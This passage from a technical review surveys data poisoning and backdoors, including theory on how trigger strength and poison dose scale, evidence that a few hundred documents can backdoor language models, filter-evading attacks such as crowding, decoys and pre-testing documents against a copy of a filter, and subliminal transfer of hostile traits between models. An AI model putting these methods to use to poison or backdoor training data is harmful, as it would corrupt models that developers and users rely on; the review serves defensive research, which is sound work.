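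The noise experiment by Ru and colleagues also departs from the quadratic law. Raising the share of random tokens from 5% to 20% increased the extra loss about fivefold, while the law predicts sixteenfold. But the law is for small η, and these shares may be too large for it to apply.

### Heavy tails and clipping

Halder and colleagues propose that the non-integer powers arise when rare, extreme examples in the data carry useful information. Suppose the chance that a clean value exceeds t falls only as t^(−q), and the learner clips every value at a cutoff τ. A low cutoff discards information from the rare large values, while a high one gives planted values more influence. The best cutoff balances these two errors and rises as η falls. This balance depends on a fractional power of η, which can produce a non-integer exponent.

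They worked this out for a regression problem in which each example involves only one of P features. The attacker plants labels that grow with the cutoff, so a looser cutoff allows more damaging poison. If every feature has plenty of clean examples, the poison is diluted and shifts each weight by about ητ. Leaving out constants, the damage is

(τ^(−(q−1)) + ητ)²,

and at the best cutoff it grows as η^(2−2/q).

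The result changes when each feature has only a few clean examples. Most features then receive no poison at all, but a single planted example can dominate the weight of the feature it hits. A share of features proportional to η each acquires a squared error of order τ², so the damage becomes

τ^(−q) + ητ²,

which at the best cutoff grows as η^(q/(q+2)).

For q = 2, the exponents are 1 with ample data and 1/2 with scarce data. Cutting the poison a hundredfold therefore reduces the harm by a factor of 100 with ample data and 10 with scarce data, compared with 10,000 under the quadratic law. Simulations matched both exponents for q between 1.5 and 4. They also showed the exponent moving from 1 to 1/2 as the number of features grew relative to the number of examples. Whenever q is above about 1.24, the exponent is lower with scarce data, so the harm falls more slowly as the poison is reduced.

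A language model has no explicit cutoff of this kind, but Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time plays the same role. They approximate the loss near the end of training as a bowl that is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Training for time T covers a fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of the distance to the minimum along a direction with curvature λ. With T = 10, that is nearly all of the distance for λ = 1 but only about 10% for λ = 0.01. With longer training, the model learns more from the flat directions, but the poison also has more time to act on them.

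In a model with 168 million parameters, Halder and colleagues found evidence of the many nearly flat directions that the theory requires. They assume, without direct evidence, that the poison's influence across those directions follows a power law and that the training runs happen to end at about the time the competing effects balance. They call the link to language models a hypothesis.

The assumption about training time is the weakest part, because the balancing time depends on η. At any fixed training time, their formula for the damage is a term proportional to η plus a term proportional to η². Over a limited range, such a sum can look like a fractional power. For example, η + 20η² rises from 0.012 at η = 1% to 0.3 at η = 10%, which looks like an exponent of 1.4. But when both terms are positive, the apparent exponent can't fall below 1. The formula at a fixed time therefore doesn't explain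 the falling exponents that Halder and colleagues report for their smaller models.

### How strong a trigger must be

Average damage on clean text says little about backdoors, which leave ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, solved a model of a backdoor attack. The clean data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes some examples from one class, shifts them by a distance α in a chosen direction v, and gives them the other class's label. The shift is the trigger and α is its strength. The learner scores an input x by

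w·x + k(u·x)² + b,

and fits w, k and b by least squares. The squared term is a single learned feature, which responds to movement along the direction u.

Without that term, the model is a linear classifier. The planted examples then shift the weights towards the trigger in proportion to ηα. The trigger moves a test input a distance α in the same direction, so the input's score changes in proportion to ηα². To keep the attack equally successful as η falls, the attacker must hold ηα² constant, so α must grow as η^(−1/2).

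With the squared term, the planted examples also create a detector for the trigger. Its coefficient k grows as ηα², and the squared feature of a triggered input grows as α², so their product changes the score by an amount proportional to ηα⁴. The necessary trigger strength α therefore scales as η^(−1/4). If the attacker plants one hundredth as many examples, the trigger has to be 10 times stronger for the linear model but only 3.2 times stronger for the model with the squared term.

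For a numerical case, measure α in units of the data's spread along the trigger, and suppose the clean classifier is 93% accurate. Seddik and Seddik state their rates as a share of one class, so poisoning 1% of that class means η = 0.5%. For small η, their formulas give these strengths for a 90% attack success rate:

| Contamination rate η | Linear model | Model with a learned feature |
|---|---|---|
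| 0.5% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.005% | 251 | 19 |

In both models, clean accuracy falls only in proportion to η², so a test on ordinary inputs would reveal very little.

Seddik and Seddik tested the two powers with η between 0.5% and 18%. They did not train on real images, but on points drawn from bell-shaped distributions with the averages and spreads of real image collections. The fitted slopes were close to −1/2 and −1/4. They also compared ordinary neural networks trained with fixed and with adaptable internal features. The networks with adaptable features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate, which supports the direction of the effect more than the exact power.

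The exact solution also sets the feature direction u to the best one for detecting the trigger, instead of letting training find it. When Seddik and Seddik trained the direction, its alignment with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. By their formula, when poison is rare, the learned feature can matter more than the linear effect with much less alignment. At η = 0.005%, the threshold is about 10%.

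They present their result as a theoretical counterpart to the finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 documents suffice whatever the size of the corpus. But their theory assumes unlimited data, so it deals with the fraction of planted examples rather than their number. If the number stays fixed while the corpus grows, η falls, and at a fixed trigger strength the attack eventually fails. Under the theory, the trigger would have to be about 2.6 times stronger to keep the attack working across the 43-fold range of corpus sizes in the language-model experiments. Learned features make dilution a weaker defence, but they don't by themselves explain why a constant number of documents is enough.

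### When a stronger trigger backfires

Seddik and Seddik assume that the attacker uses the same trigger strength during training and when attacking the trained model. In practice, the size of a sticker on a road sign, for example, may limit the later trigger, while the attacker can plant training pictures with a trigger of any strength. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights. It finds that strengthening the training trigger helps the attacker only up to a point.

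The reason is that an exaggerated trigger is too easy to learn. If a planted example lies a distance α along the trigger, a weight of 1/α in that direction is enough to change its score by 1. A later trigger of strength 0.5 then changes the score by 0.5 if α was 1, but by only 0.05 if α was 10. When α is very small, on the other hand, the planted examples teach the model little about the trigger. With squared loss, the learned weight along the trigger is approximately

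Aα/(B + Cα²),

where A, B and C don't depend on α. It peaks at α = sqrt(B/C) and then declines.

Clean accuracy rises with α at the same time, because strongly marked examples interfere less with what the model learns about the others. This second effect depends on limited data, and in the theory it disappears when examples vastly outnumber features. Flynn and colleagues saw both effects in an image network, ResNet-18, with η = 5% and a two-by-two-pixel mark. A defender therefore can't assume that the most conspicuous training trigger is the most dangerous.

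Their theory also shows that the best direction for a trigger is the one in which the clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik's formula gives the same result, although they describe it the other way round in their text. In the formula, the necessary trigger strength is proportional to the clean data's spread along the trigger, because clean examples that vary in that direction weaken the planted association. At any poisoning rate, the necessary strength falls to zero as the spread does.

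### Spare capacity

A theory based on numbers of examples becomes possible when there is no spread at all. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives the example of a spam filter and a special character that honest mail never contains. The attacker takes typical spam, adds the character and labels it legitimate. No honest message affects the weight on that character, so the filter can fit the planted mail perfectly without misfiling anything else.

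Manoj and Blum define a problem's memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs to which a model can assign any combination of labels while still classifying the honest data correctly. They assume that some rule in the class makes no errors on honest data, and that the learner picks a rule with the fewest training errors. Under these assumptions, a backdoor is possible exactly when the capacity, counting only groups that an allowed trigger can produce, is at least one. If the capacity is k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

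The proof treats the backdoor as a second learning problem inside the first. The planted examples are a random sample of triggered inputs, and the learner finds a rule that fits them all. By the usual theory of generalisation, a rule that fits enough of them will also give the attacker's label to most new triggered inputs. The number needed is of order

(d + ln(1/δ))/e,

where d is the VC dimension, e is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the chance that the attack misses this target. With d = 100 and e = δ = 5%, that is about 2,000 before constant factors, whether there are ten thousand honest examples or ten billion.

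A linear classifier has spare capacity when the honest data occupy only some of the available dimensions. If they occupy 50 dimensions out of 1,000, the capacity is at least 950. The attacker may not need to know which dimensions are unused. When there are many more dimensions than the data use and the classes are well separated, a random direction lies mostly in the unused dimensions and works as a trigger.

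The capacity can also be zero, for example when the boundary is a straight line through the origin and honest data can occur anywhere in a convex region around it. Any rule that is right on all honest data must use the true boundary, so there is no room for a backdoor. Limiting the size of the weights can help too. Manoj and Blum proved that if the trigger moves inputs by no more than the gap between the classes, a linear learner restricted to wide-margin boundaries can't fit a sufficiently poisoned training set perfectly. The remaining training loss is a warning sign of poisoning.

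These theorems explain why the necessary number of planted examples need not grow with the corpus, but they don't explain why that number is near 250. The VC dimension of a network with billions of parameters is enormous, so the formula would give a number far larger than the experiments needed. The formula is only an upper bound, so the experiments don't contradict it. The theorem also requires a model that fits its training data without error, and language models don't fit web text that well.

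### Cells with almost no clean examples

Xu and Mannor's cells may explain how a negligible contamination rate could produce a reliable backdoor. This is an inference from their mismatch formula and the results on spare capacity, and nobody has proved it for language models.

In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the data. If η is this fraction and the largest loss M is 1, the poisoning raises the mismatch formula's bound on average loss by at most 2ηM, or about 0.000003. The bound weights each cell by its share of test data, and inputs containing a secret trigger almost never appear in ordinary use, so even a loss of 1 on every input in their cell would barely change the average.

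Once an attacker supplies the trigger, all the test inputs come from that cell. The training and test distributions then hardly overlap, the sum of their differences is close to 2, and the bound becomes useless. Inside the cell, the share of poisoned examples is

m/(m + c),

where m is the number of planted examples and c the number of clean ones. With 250 planted and 10 clean, it is 96%. The rest of the corpus doesn't enter the formula, so adding a trillion tokens of clean text changes nothing unless some of it falls in the same cell.

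For a string that honest writers never use, c stays near zero, so the number of planted documents needed should stay roughly constant as the corpus grows. For an ordinary phrase that occurs in one document per million, c is 100 in a corpus of 100 million documents and 10,000 in one of 10 billion, so planting a contrary response to that phrase should become harder. Hu and colleagues used a naturally occurring trigger, but they trained every model on the same amount of text, so their experiment doesn't test this prediction.

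This picture leaves out what a network learns from the rest of its data. Meaningless strings in ordinary text, for example, are rarely followed by pages of gibberish, and the planted examples have to outweigh that pattern. If a language model only took a vote within each cell, one planted document would determine the output in an empty cell, yet 100 documents failed to produce the gibberish backdoor. The cells also don't have sharp edges, since the German-switching models at first responded to strings resembling the trigger as well.

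### A test on the Lethal Dose Conjecture

In the conjecture by Wang and colleagues, the tolerable dose is N/n, where N is the corpus size and n is the number of clean examples a learner needs. This dose grows with the corpus, which seems at first to contradict the cell reading.

The two agree when the labels of different inputs are unrelated. If a cell has probability p, then n is about 1/p and the dose is about Np, the expected number of clean examples in the cell. For a secret trigger, Np is close to zero and so is the tolerable dose.

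The agreement also holds when the learner can already sort inputs into groups and only has to name the groups, since each group then acts as one cell. It fails for overlapping bell-shaped classes, because the right answer then depends on the class centres, which the learner estimates from examples in many cells. Counting the clean examples near one input therefore doesn't give the dose.

Triggered text probably lies between these cases. A learner that ignored meaningless strings could learn to continue a triggered sentence correctly from ordinary sentences alone. If it needed 10,000 clean documents to do so, a corpus of 100 million would give a dose of about 10,000, far above 250. The experiments are consistent with this estimate because they used ordinary training, while the conjecture concerns the best possible defence. The estimate suggests that a better learner could resist far more poison,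 provided it had some basis for ignoring the trigger.

### Why models must learn from rare examples

Ignoring whatever only a few training examples support would defend against some poisoning but can also make a model less accurate. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why. Many real datasets have a long tail of rare subgroups, such as unusual birds seen from unusual angles, and a model may have only one example of each to learn from. Feldman calls a label memorised if the model gives it when the example is in the training set but is unlikely to give it when the example is left out.

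Some of these single examples come from subgroups so rare that they will hardly ever appear again, so memorising those examples barely helps. Others come from subgroups with a frequency of around 1/n, where n is the size of the training set. There are many such subgroups, so together they make up a sizeable share of future inputs. The learner can't tell from one example which kind it has, so it has to memorise both to do well.

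Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 possible items, where the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, appear only once. Each of these that a model fails to fit adds about 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a model that ignores all 8,500 loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

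The same reasoning applies to some false labels. If a mislabelled picture belongs to a well-represented subgroup, the other pictures show that the label is wrong, and memorising it can do harm. But if the picture is the only one of its kind, its label is still the best available guess, as long as most labels are right. A learner therefore has reason to fit an example planted in an otherwise empty cell. It has even more reason to fit 250 consistent documents, because they look more like a small genuine subgroup than a single error does.

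Experiments support the general argument. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that image networks memorise outliers and mislabelled pictures, as well as examples that significantly improve accuracy on similar test pictures. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets, and that memorisation can hurt when many labels are wrong.

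Differential privacy limits the influence of any one example, so training with it gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost by avoiding memorisation. Feldman cites results in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers.

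## Experiments with filtering and robust training

Defenders have tried many ways of removing bad training examples or reducing their influence. How well these methods work depends heavily on where the errors come from. Random errors tend to cancel out, and a defence may stop an attacker who is unaware of it, but an attacker who knows the defence can design poisoned examples to get past it.

### Outlier filters on simple classifiers

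Steinhardt and colleagues tested two filters with support vector machines. One discards examples that lie too far from the centre of their class. The other discards examples that lie too far out along the line joining the two class centres. In the version of the test that was easier for the defender, the filters used the true centres, which no real defender knows. The attacker knew the filters and could add points equal to 30% of the clean data (η = 23%). On pictures of the digits 1 and 7, and on pictures of dogs and fish, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%. Their approximate upper bounds on the error under any attack were 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish.

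Film reviews were much easier to attack. Planted reviews equal to only 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filters still used the true centres. The classifier's input records which of 89,527 words a review contains, and most of those words are irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. This gives an attacker many ways to build misleading reviews that are no farther from the centre than genuine ones.

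A real defender has to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data. An attacker who added 30% poisoned data could exploit this to raise the error on the digits from 1% to 40%. The attacker put nearly all the planted points in one place, which pulled a class centre towards them and rotated the line between the centres, so that points far outside the original limits passed the filter. When the attacker added 5% or less, both image datasets remained safe.

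Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, went on to attack five filters at once. Besides the two above, they included filters that discard examples with high loss, examples far from their nearest neighbours, and examples that don't fit the main directions of variation in the data. None of the older attacks they tried got past these filters. Their own attacks did, using two ideas:

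- **Crowding.** A planted point far from all honest data looks isolated, but a pile of planted points does not, because each has the others as neighbours. For a support vector machine with two classes, two distinct points, repeated as often as necessary, can do as much damage as any larger variety.
- **Decoys.** The attacker first picks a bad model that still fits the clean training data fairly well, then looks for points that would make training arrive at it. By requiring these points to have low loss under the bad model, the attacker also gets them past the loss filter.

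Planted points equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error on the Enron spam collection from 3% to 24%, and on the film reviews from 12% to 29%. The attacker didn't need to know which of the five filters the defender would use. The attack again had little effect on the digits at this rate.

Koh and colleagues also found that a heavier penalty on large weights can make a classifier easier to poison. A planted point stops influencing a support vector machine once the machine fits it with enough margin. A heavier penalty can keep the weights too small to reach that margin, so the point continues to influence the machine. They conclude that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, as in a noisy natural process, and that a defence against poisoning has to allow for coordination among the planted points.

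### SEVER under attack

SEVER, which filters examples by their gradients, accounts for coordination among planted examples. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Sever* on the Enron emails, using the attack algorithm that had beaten the five filters. They tried 96 settings of the attack and reported the most damaging ones. With planted emails equal to 1% of the clean data, SEVER's worst error was 7.3%, while the other defences' errors ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%.

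At 3% corruption, SEVER's error reached 13.5% because the filter missed some of the planted emails. The model classified these emails correctly in the first round, so their gradients were zero, and the filter could detect them only after it had removed the other planted emails. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% on the six attacks that had evaded the filter this way. However, the researchers added that round after seeing the attacks succeed, and another attack might require a fourth.

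| Data | Planted points, relative to clean data | Defence | Error without poison | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 30% | Distance filters, true centres | 1% | at most 4% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 30% | Distance filters, estimated centres | 1% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | 30% | Distance filters, estimated centres | 1% | 22% |
| Film reviews | 3% | Distance filters, true centres | 12% | 23% |
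| Film reviews | 3% | Five common filters | 12% | 29% |
| Enron emails | 3% | Five common filters | 3% | 24% |
| Enron emails | 1% | SEVER, two rounds | 3% | 7.3% |
| Enron emails | 3% | SEVER, three rounds | 3% | about 7.4% |

The other test on real data used measurements of how strongly 4,084 drug candidates act on a protein. The planted examples pushed the regression towards ignoring its inputs. With 10% added, SEVER had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.23 on clean data and 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences. Most of the other defences did worse than no defence at all, because they mainly removed clean examples and so gave the planted ones more weight.

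These gains were measured against an attacker who tuned an existing attack to SEVER. That is a stronger test than most defences get, but a weaker one than an attack designed for SEVER from the start. The theorem behind SEVER covers every attack, but it doesn't apply to the simpler version used in the experiments, which removes a fixed share of the examples in each round.

The related filter for averages, from Diakonikolas and colleagues, has had an easier test, on errors that were not designed to defeat it. In European genetic data, the two main directions of variation roughly reproduce a map of the continent. A few corrupted samples distort the map beyond recognition, and the filter restores it. Such errors can arise when someone pools two medical studies of different populations.

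### Random label errors

Neural networks can tolerate many random label errors without any filter. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels. With 100 random labels for every clean one, a network still recognised over 90% of handwritten digits. With ten random labels per clean one, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 85%.

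When each picture of a digit has one correct label and 100 random ones, about ten of the random labels are also right by chance, because there are ten digits. The correct digit therefore gets 11 labels on average, and every other digit gets ten. The errors are spread evenly and roughly cancel, which leaves a small but consistent signal. The network needs more data to learn from that signal as the number of random labels grows. About 2,000 clean labels were enough for 90% accuracy with ten random labels per clean label, but 10,000 were necessary with 50.

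Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a matching theorem. Suppose each label is wrong with probability p, and all K − 1 wrong classes are equally likely. The correct class is still the most common one as long as 1 − p > p/(K − 1), which simplifies to

p < (K − 1)/K.

Below this threshold, suitable networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows. For ten classes, the threshold is 90% wrong labels. The digit experiment was just under it, with 90 of every 101 labels wrong (89%).

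Rolnick and colleagues explicitly assume that the errors come from a random process, not an adversary. This assumption matters because a few coordinated labels can do more harm than many random ones. If a hundred random labels leave the correct digit ahead by 11 votes to 10, adding two labels for the same wrong digit would put it ahead by 12 to 11.

### Spectral signatures

Backdoors barely change a network's average error, so a filter can't detect them from that error. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) applied the idea behind the robust filter to a network's internal representation of each picture, the list of numbers it computes shortly before its answer. They trained a network on the suspect data and then, for each label, removed the pictures whose representations lay farthest out along the direction of greatest variation. They removed one and a half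 times as many pictures as they thought the attacker had planted, and trained a new network on the rest.

The method works only if the network has learned the backdoor. Because the trigger strongly predicts the attacker's label, training amplifies it, which separates the planted pictures from the clean ones in the network's internal representation. The same calculation fails on raw pixels. Tran and colleagues also tried robust training methods similar to SEVER, but these could not reliably detect the planted pictures, which fits the view that such methods protect average performance.

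The experiments tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per label, by adding 250 or 500 pictures of another class with a small mark and a false label. In the highlighted cases, the attack success rate was between 74% and 99.9% before filtering. Afterwards it was within about one percentage point of the rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the same mistakes. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed near 92.5%. Because the label the attacker chose is unknown, the filter removes pictures from all ten labels. When 250 pictures are planted, it discards 3,750, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

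A theorem guarantees the separation if the averages of the planted and clean pictures with a given label are at least σ·sqrt(6/ε) apart, where ε is the fraction that are planted and neither group varies by more than σ in any direction. The required distance is about 11σ for 250 planted pictures among 5,250, and 77σ when only 0.1% are planted, so the condition is harder to meet when planted pictures are rarer.

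Attackers soon found ways to avoid the separation. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) planted pictures that carry neither a visible trigger nor a false label. Of 800 pictures, 100 were poisoned. The spectral method flagged 135, and in most cases it found none of the poisoned ones, while a random choice would have found about 17. *Witches' Brew* (2020) makes faint changes to correctly labelled pictures, and ordinary outlier detection finds these little better than chance. When a filter removed 500 pictures from a class, 248 were poisoned, compared with 200 for random guessing.

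### What recent benchmarks find

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and reran about 15 of the methods in more than 3,000 experiments. Only about 58% of the defences had been tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it. More than 73% of the evaluations used MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are small, easy datasets.

Many methods failed on harder data. On CIFAR-100, the spectral filter left an average attack success rate of 41% when η was 0.5% and 95% when η was 20%. Part of this failure comes from the set-up. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with only 500 training pictures each. If all the planted pictures get the same label, η = 0.5% means 250 of them beside 500 clean ones in that class. At η = 5% there are 2,500, so the planted pictures are the majority, and a method designed to find a deviating minority can't be expected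 to remove them. Tran and colleagues never planted more than one picture for every ten clean ones.

On ImageNet, only one of the methods, Metasift, was usable. It kept attack success at or below 1% and accuracy between 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, it cut accuracy to around 12%. Another method almost eliminated the backdoor on CIFAR-100 at low poisoning rates, but left the network only about 3% accurate. Reporting only the attack success rate hides failures like this, since a ruined network doesn't respond to triggers either. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably underestimates several of them.

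Unequal class sizes also make planted data harder to detect. Lin and colleagues made the largest class of digits up to 200 times as big as the smallest and tested three existing detectors on a simple backdoor. At a ratio of two, the detectors caught 62%, 88% and 99% of the planted pictures. At a ratio of 100, one detector caught all of them but also flagged 84% of the clean pictures. At a ratio of 200, none caught more than 0.1%. These detectors rely on statistics for whole classes, which are unreliable when a class has few members. Real datasets are usually unbalanced, so this weakness matters even against an attacker who knows nothing about the defence.

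Some papers on newer defences report success against adaptive attackers. The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) depends on telling planted pictures from honest ones, so the attacker makes the two resemble each other inside the network. The defence still reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 80.8% to 1.9%. But the attack had also lowered ordinary accuracy to 75.6%, which a victim would probably notice, and its disguise worked poorly once the defender trained the network without the attacker's objective. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that weaken several detectors that inspect one input at a time, for instance by making the network's predictions as uncertain for triggered inputs as for normal ones.

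In these tests, the inventors of a defence usually also design the attack on it. A good result against their own attack is only moderate evidence that the defence works, because the filters that Koh and colleagues broke had also looked adequate until someone set out to defeat them.

### Filtering text for language models

Language model developers filter text mainly to improve quality. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo et al., 2024) used a classifier to select educational pages from a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The selection kept only 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the text, but models trained on it did markedly better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) found that filtering for quality and filtering for toxicity have opposing effects on benchmark results and on the risk of toxic output.

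A quality filter may help or hurt an attacker. It removes crude spam, but a planted document that passes makes up a larger share of what remains. In the FineWeb case, that share would rise more than elevenfold. The experiments with a fixed number of planted documents suggest that the share matters little and that an attack depends mainly on how many documents get through. If a filter stops 99% of them, an attacker who needs 250 has to plant 25,000. This is a real obstacle unless the attacker can run a copy of the filter, test each document in advance and publish only those that pass.

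Deduplication removes repeated text and loses little useful data, because a copy remains. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a standard web corpus. After they removed duplicates, models reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. Deduplication also stops an attacker who posts one page thousands of times, but not one who writes different text around the same trigger.

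Loss truncation drops the examples that a partly trained model finds hardest to predict. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) applied it to headline generation, where some human-written headlines mention facts that the article doesn't contain. Ordinary training forces the model to give such headlines some probability, because the loss has no maximum. Dropping the high-loss examples made the model's headlines harder to distinguish from human ones. Like other forms of trimming, loss truncation also discards rare but correct examples.

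High loss can be a misleading sign of poisoning. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), planted pictures often have unusually low loss early in training, because the trigger makes them easy to learn. One defence isolates the low-loss examples and then trains the network to unlearn them. In text, the loss depends on what the attacker plants. Random gibberish has a high loss, so truncation might well catch the documents behind the gibberish backdoor, but a fluent page that recommends a harmful command would have an ordinary loss.

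When developers know what to exclude, removing documents before pretraining can work very well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out text that could help someone build biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models resisted learning this material during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering suits a topic spread over many documents because a model learns little from the few that the filter misses. It is less suited to backdoors, because a few hundred missed documents can be enough to create one and the defender doesn't know what subject to filter for.

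Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that a defender can examine each example's gradient. *GradSentry* (2026) filters out examples whose gradients are spread evenly over many directions, because planted examples tend to have such gradients, while those of clean examples tend to be concentrated in a few directions. In one test, the attacker knew the method, its threshold and the layer it examines, and tried to make planted examples resemble complex clean ones. The filter still caught every planted example on three question-answering datasets, and attack success rates, which had been between 66% and 99.95%, fell to zero. On one dataset, the reported scores imply that about 43% of the removed examples were clean, although the model's accuracy didn't fall. The attacker had to keep the original trigger and target output, so an attacker who could change them might do better.

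### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filters that judge text by its content can miss harmful examples that contain nothing recognisable. In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) passed a preference from one language model to another through lists of numbers. They instructed the first model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue the lists. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remainder. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls over 60% of the time, up from 12%.

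A harmful trait passed to students in the same way. The teacher had become broadly hostile after training on insecure computer code. Cloud and colleagues also deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave hostile or dangerous answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

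The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a hidden message that any reader could decode. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher has taken one small step away from them, then a small step of training the student to imitate the teacher cannot move the student away from the teacher's behaviour, whatever the training inputs. The student's weights shift in a direction that overlaps with the teacher's shift, so the student picks up the trait.

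The risk is greatest when a developer trains a model on the output of a closely related model, which is common practice. Filtering the content gives little protection in that case, and records of which model produced the data would be more useful. This experiment did not test an attacker on the open web, where most text comes from people or unrelated models.

### Correcting preference data

The labels on pairs of answers in preference data are noisy because people misread, disagree or click the wrong button. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on such pairs without building a separate model of human preferences. Let h measure how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, multiplied by a constant. The loss is

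L(h) = ln(1 + e^(−h)),

which is small when the model clearly favours the preferred answer. If someone flips the label, the loss becomes L(−h).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label is flipped independently with a known probability η below one half. They replace the loss with

[(1 − η)·L(h) − η·L(−h)] / (1 − 2η).

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. If η = 0.2 and h = 2, then L(h) = 0.13 and L(−h) = 2.13. The corrected loss is −0.54 for an unflipped pair and 2.79 for a flipped pair, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, which matches L(h). Ordinary DPO would instead average 0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 2.13 = 0.53 and so push the model towards weaker preferences than people have.

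The correction removes the bias but increases the variance. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the model's shortfall grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η). To offset this, the developer needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data, or 2.8 times as much at η = 0.2 and 25 times at η = 0.4. In experiments on generating favourable film reviews and on a public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, the corrected loss was more robust to noisy labels than ordinary DPO.

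The method gives almost no protection against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. If 1% of the pairs concern one company and the attacker flips all of their labels, the overall flip rate is only η = 0.01. The correction then barely changes the loss, and the model learns the reverse of what people prefer on that subject.

Later work drops the assumption of random flips. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) lets an adversary alter a fraction η of the pairs in any way, including the answers themselves. Its algorithms estimate human preferences with robust statistics, keep a set of estimates that the data can't rule out, and choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable one. The guarantees hold against an attacker who knows the method, but they cover only average performance and require strong assumptions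 about how preferences depend on measurable features.

### Learning images from damaged pictures

Image generators can learn from damaged pictures if the developer knows how the damage arose. Suppose a faulty sensor has deleted most pixels of every training picture at random. A network trained to reproduce these pictures would learn to generate pictures with holes. Ambient Diffusion, a method that Daras, Shah and colleagues introduced in 2023, deletes a few more pixels and trains the network to restore the picture. The loss counts every pixel that survived the original damage, including those the method then deleted. The input doesn't show which holes are new, so the network can only do well by filling in all of them. With 90% of the pixels missing, the network still learned to generate whole faces and animals.

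Models trained only on noisy pictures are noticeably worse than those trained on clean ones. Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis measured the difference in *How Much is a Noisy Image Worth?* (2025) by training more than 80 models on datasets of 30,000 to 1.3 million pictures corrupted by random noise of known strength. Noisy pictures alone never matched clean ones at these sizes, but a mixture of 10% clean and 90% very noisy pictures came close to a clean dataset of the same total size. The models can learn overall composition from the noisy pictures and fine detail from the clean ones.

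The training step works only because the damage is random, of a known type, and independent of the picture's content. Damage from an attacker who swaps captions or adds a trigger to selected pictures meets none of these conditions.

One result on image generators covers a deliberate attacker, at least in theory. A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which produces artificial data, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish that data from the training data. In *Robust Estimation and Generative Adversarial Nets*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2018) studied a very simple generator that draws data from a bell curve in d dimensions and can only move the curve's centre.

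If the discriminator just takes a weighted sum of the coordinates, it finds no difference once both sets of data have the same average. The generator therefore settles on the ordinary mean, which is not robust. Adding a hidden layer of units with bounded output changes this. A planted point can then influence the discriminator only by a limited amount, however far away it lies. Gao, Liu and colleagues proved that under Huber's model the error of the learned centre is of order

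sqrt(d/n) + η,

which is the best any method can achieve. The proof assumes that training finds the exact solution of the contest between the two networks, which nobody can guarantee in practice. It also relies on a generator that can't produce outliers. A generator flexible enough for photographs could learn to imitate the planted pictures along with the honest ones, and would then have no reason to ignore them.

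## Measurements of the open web and reports from practice

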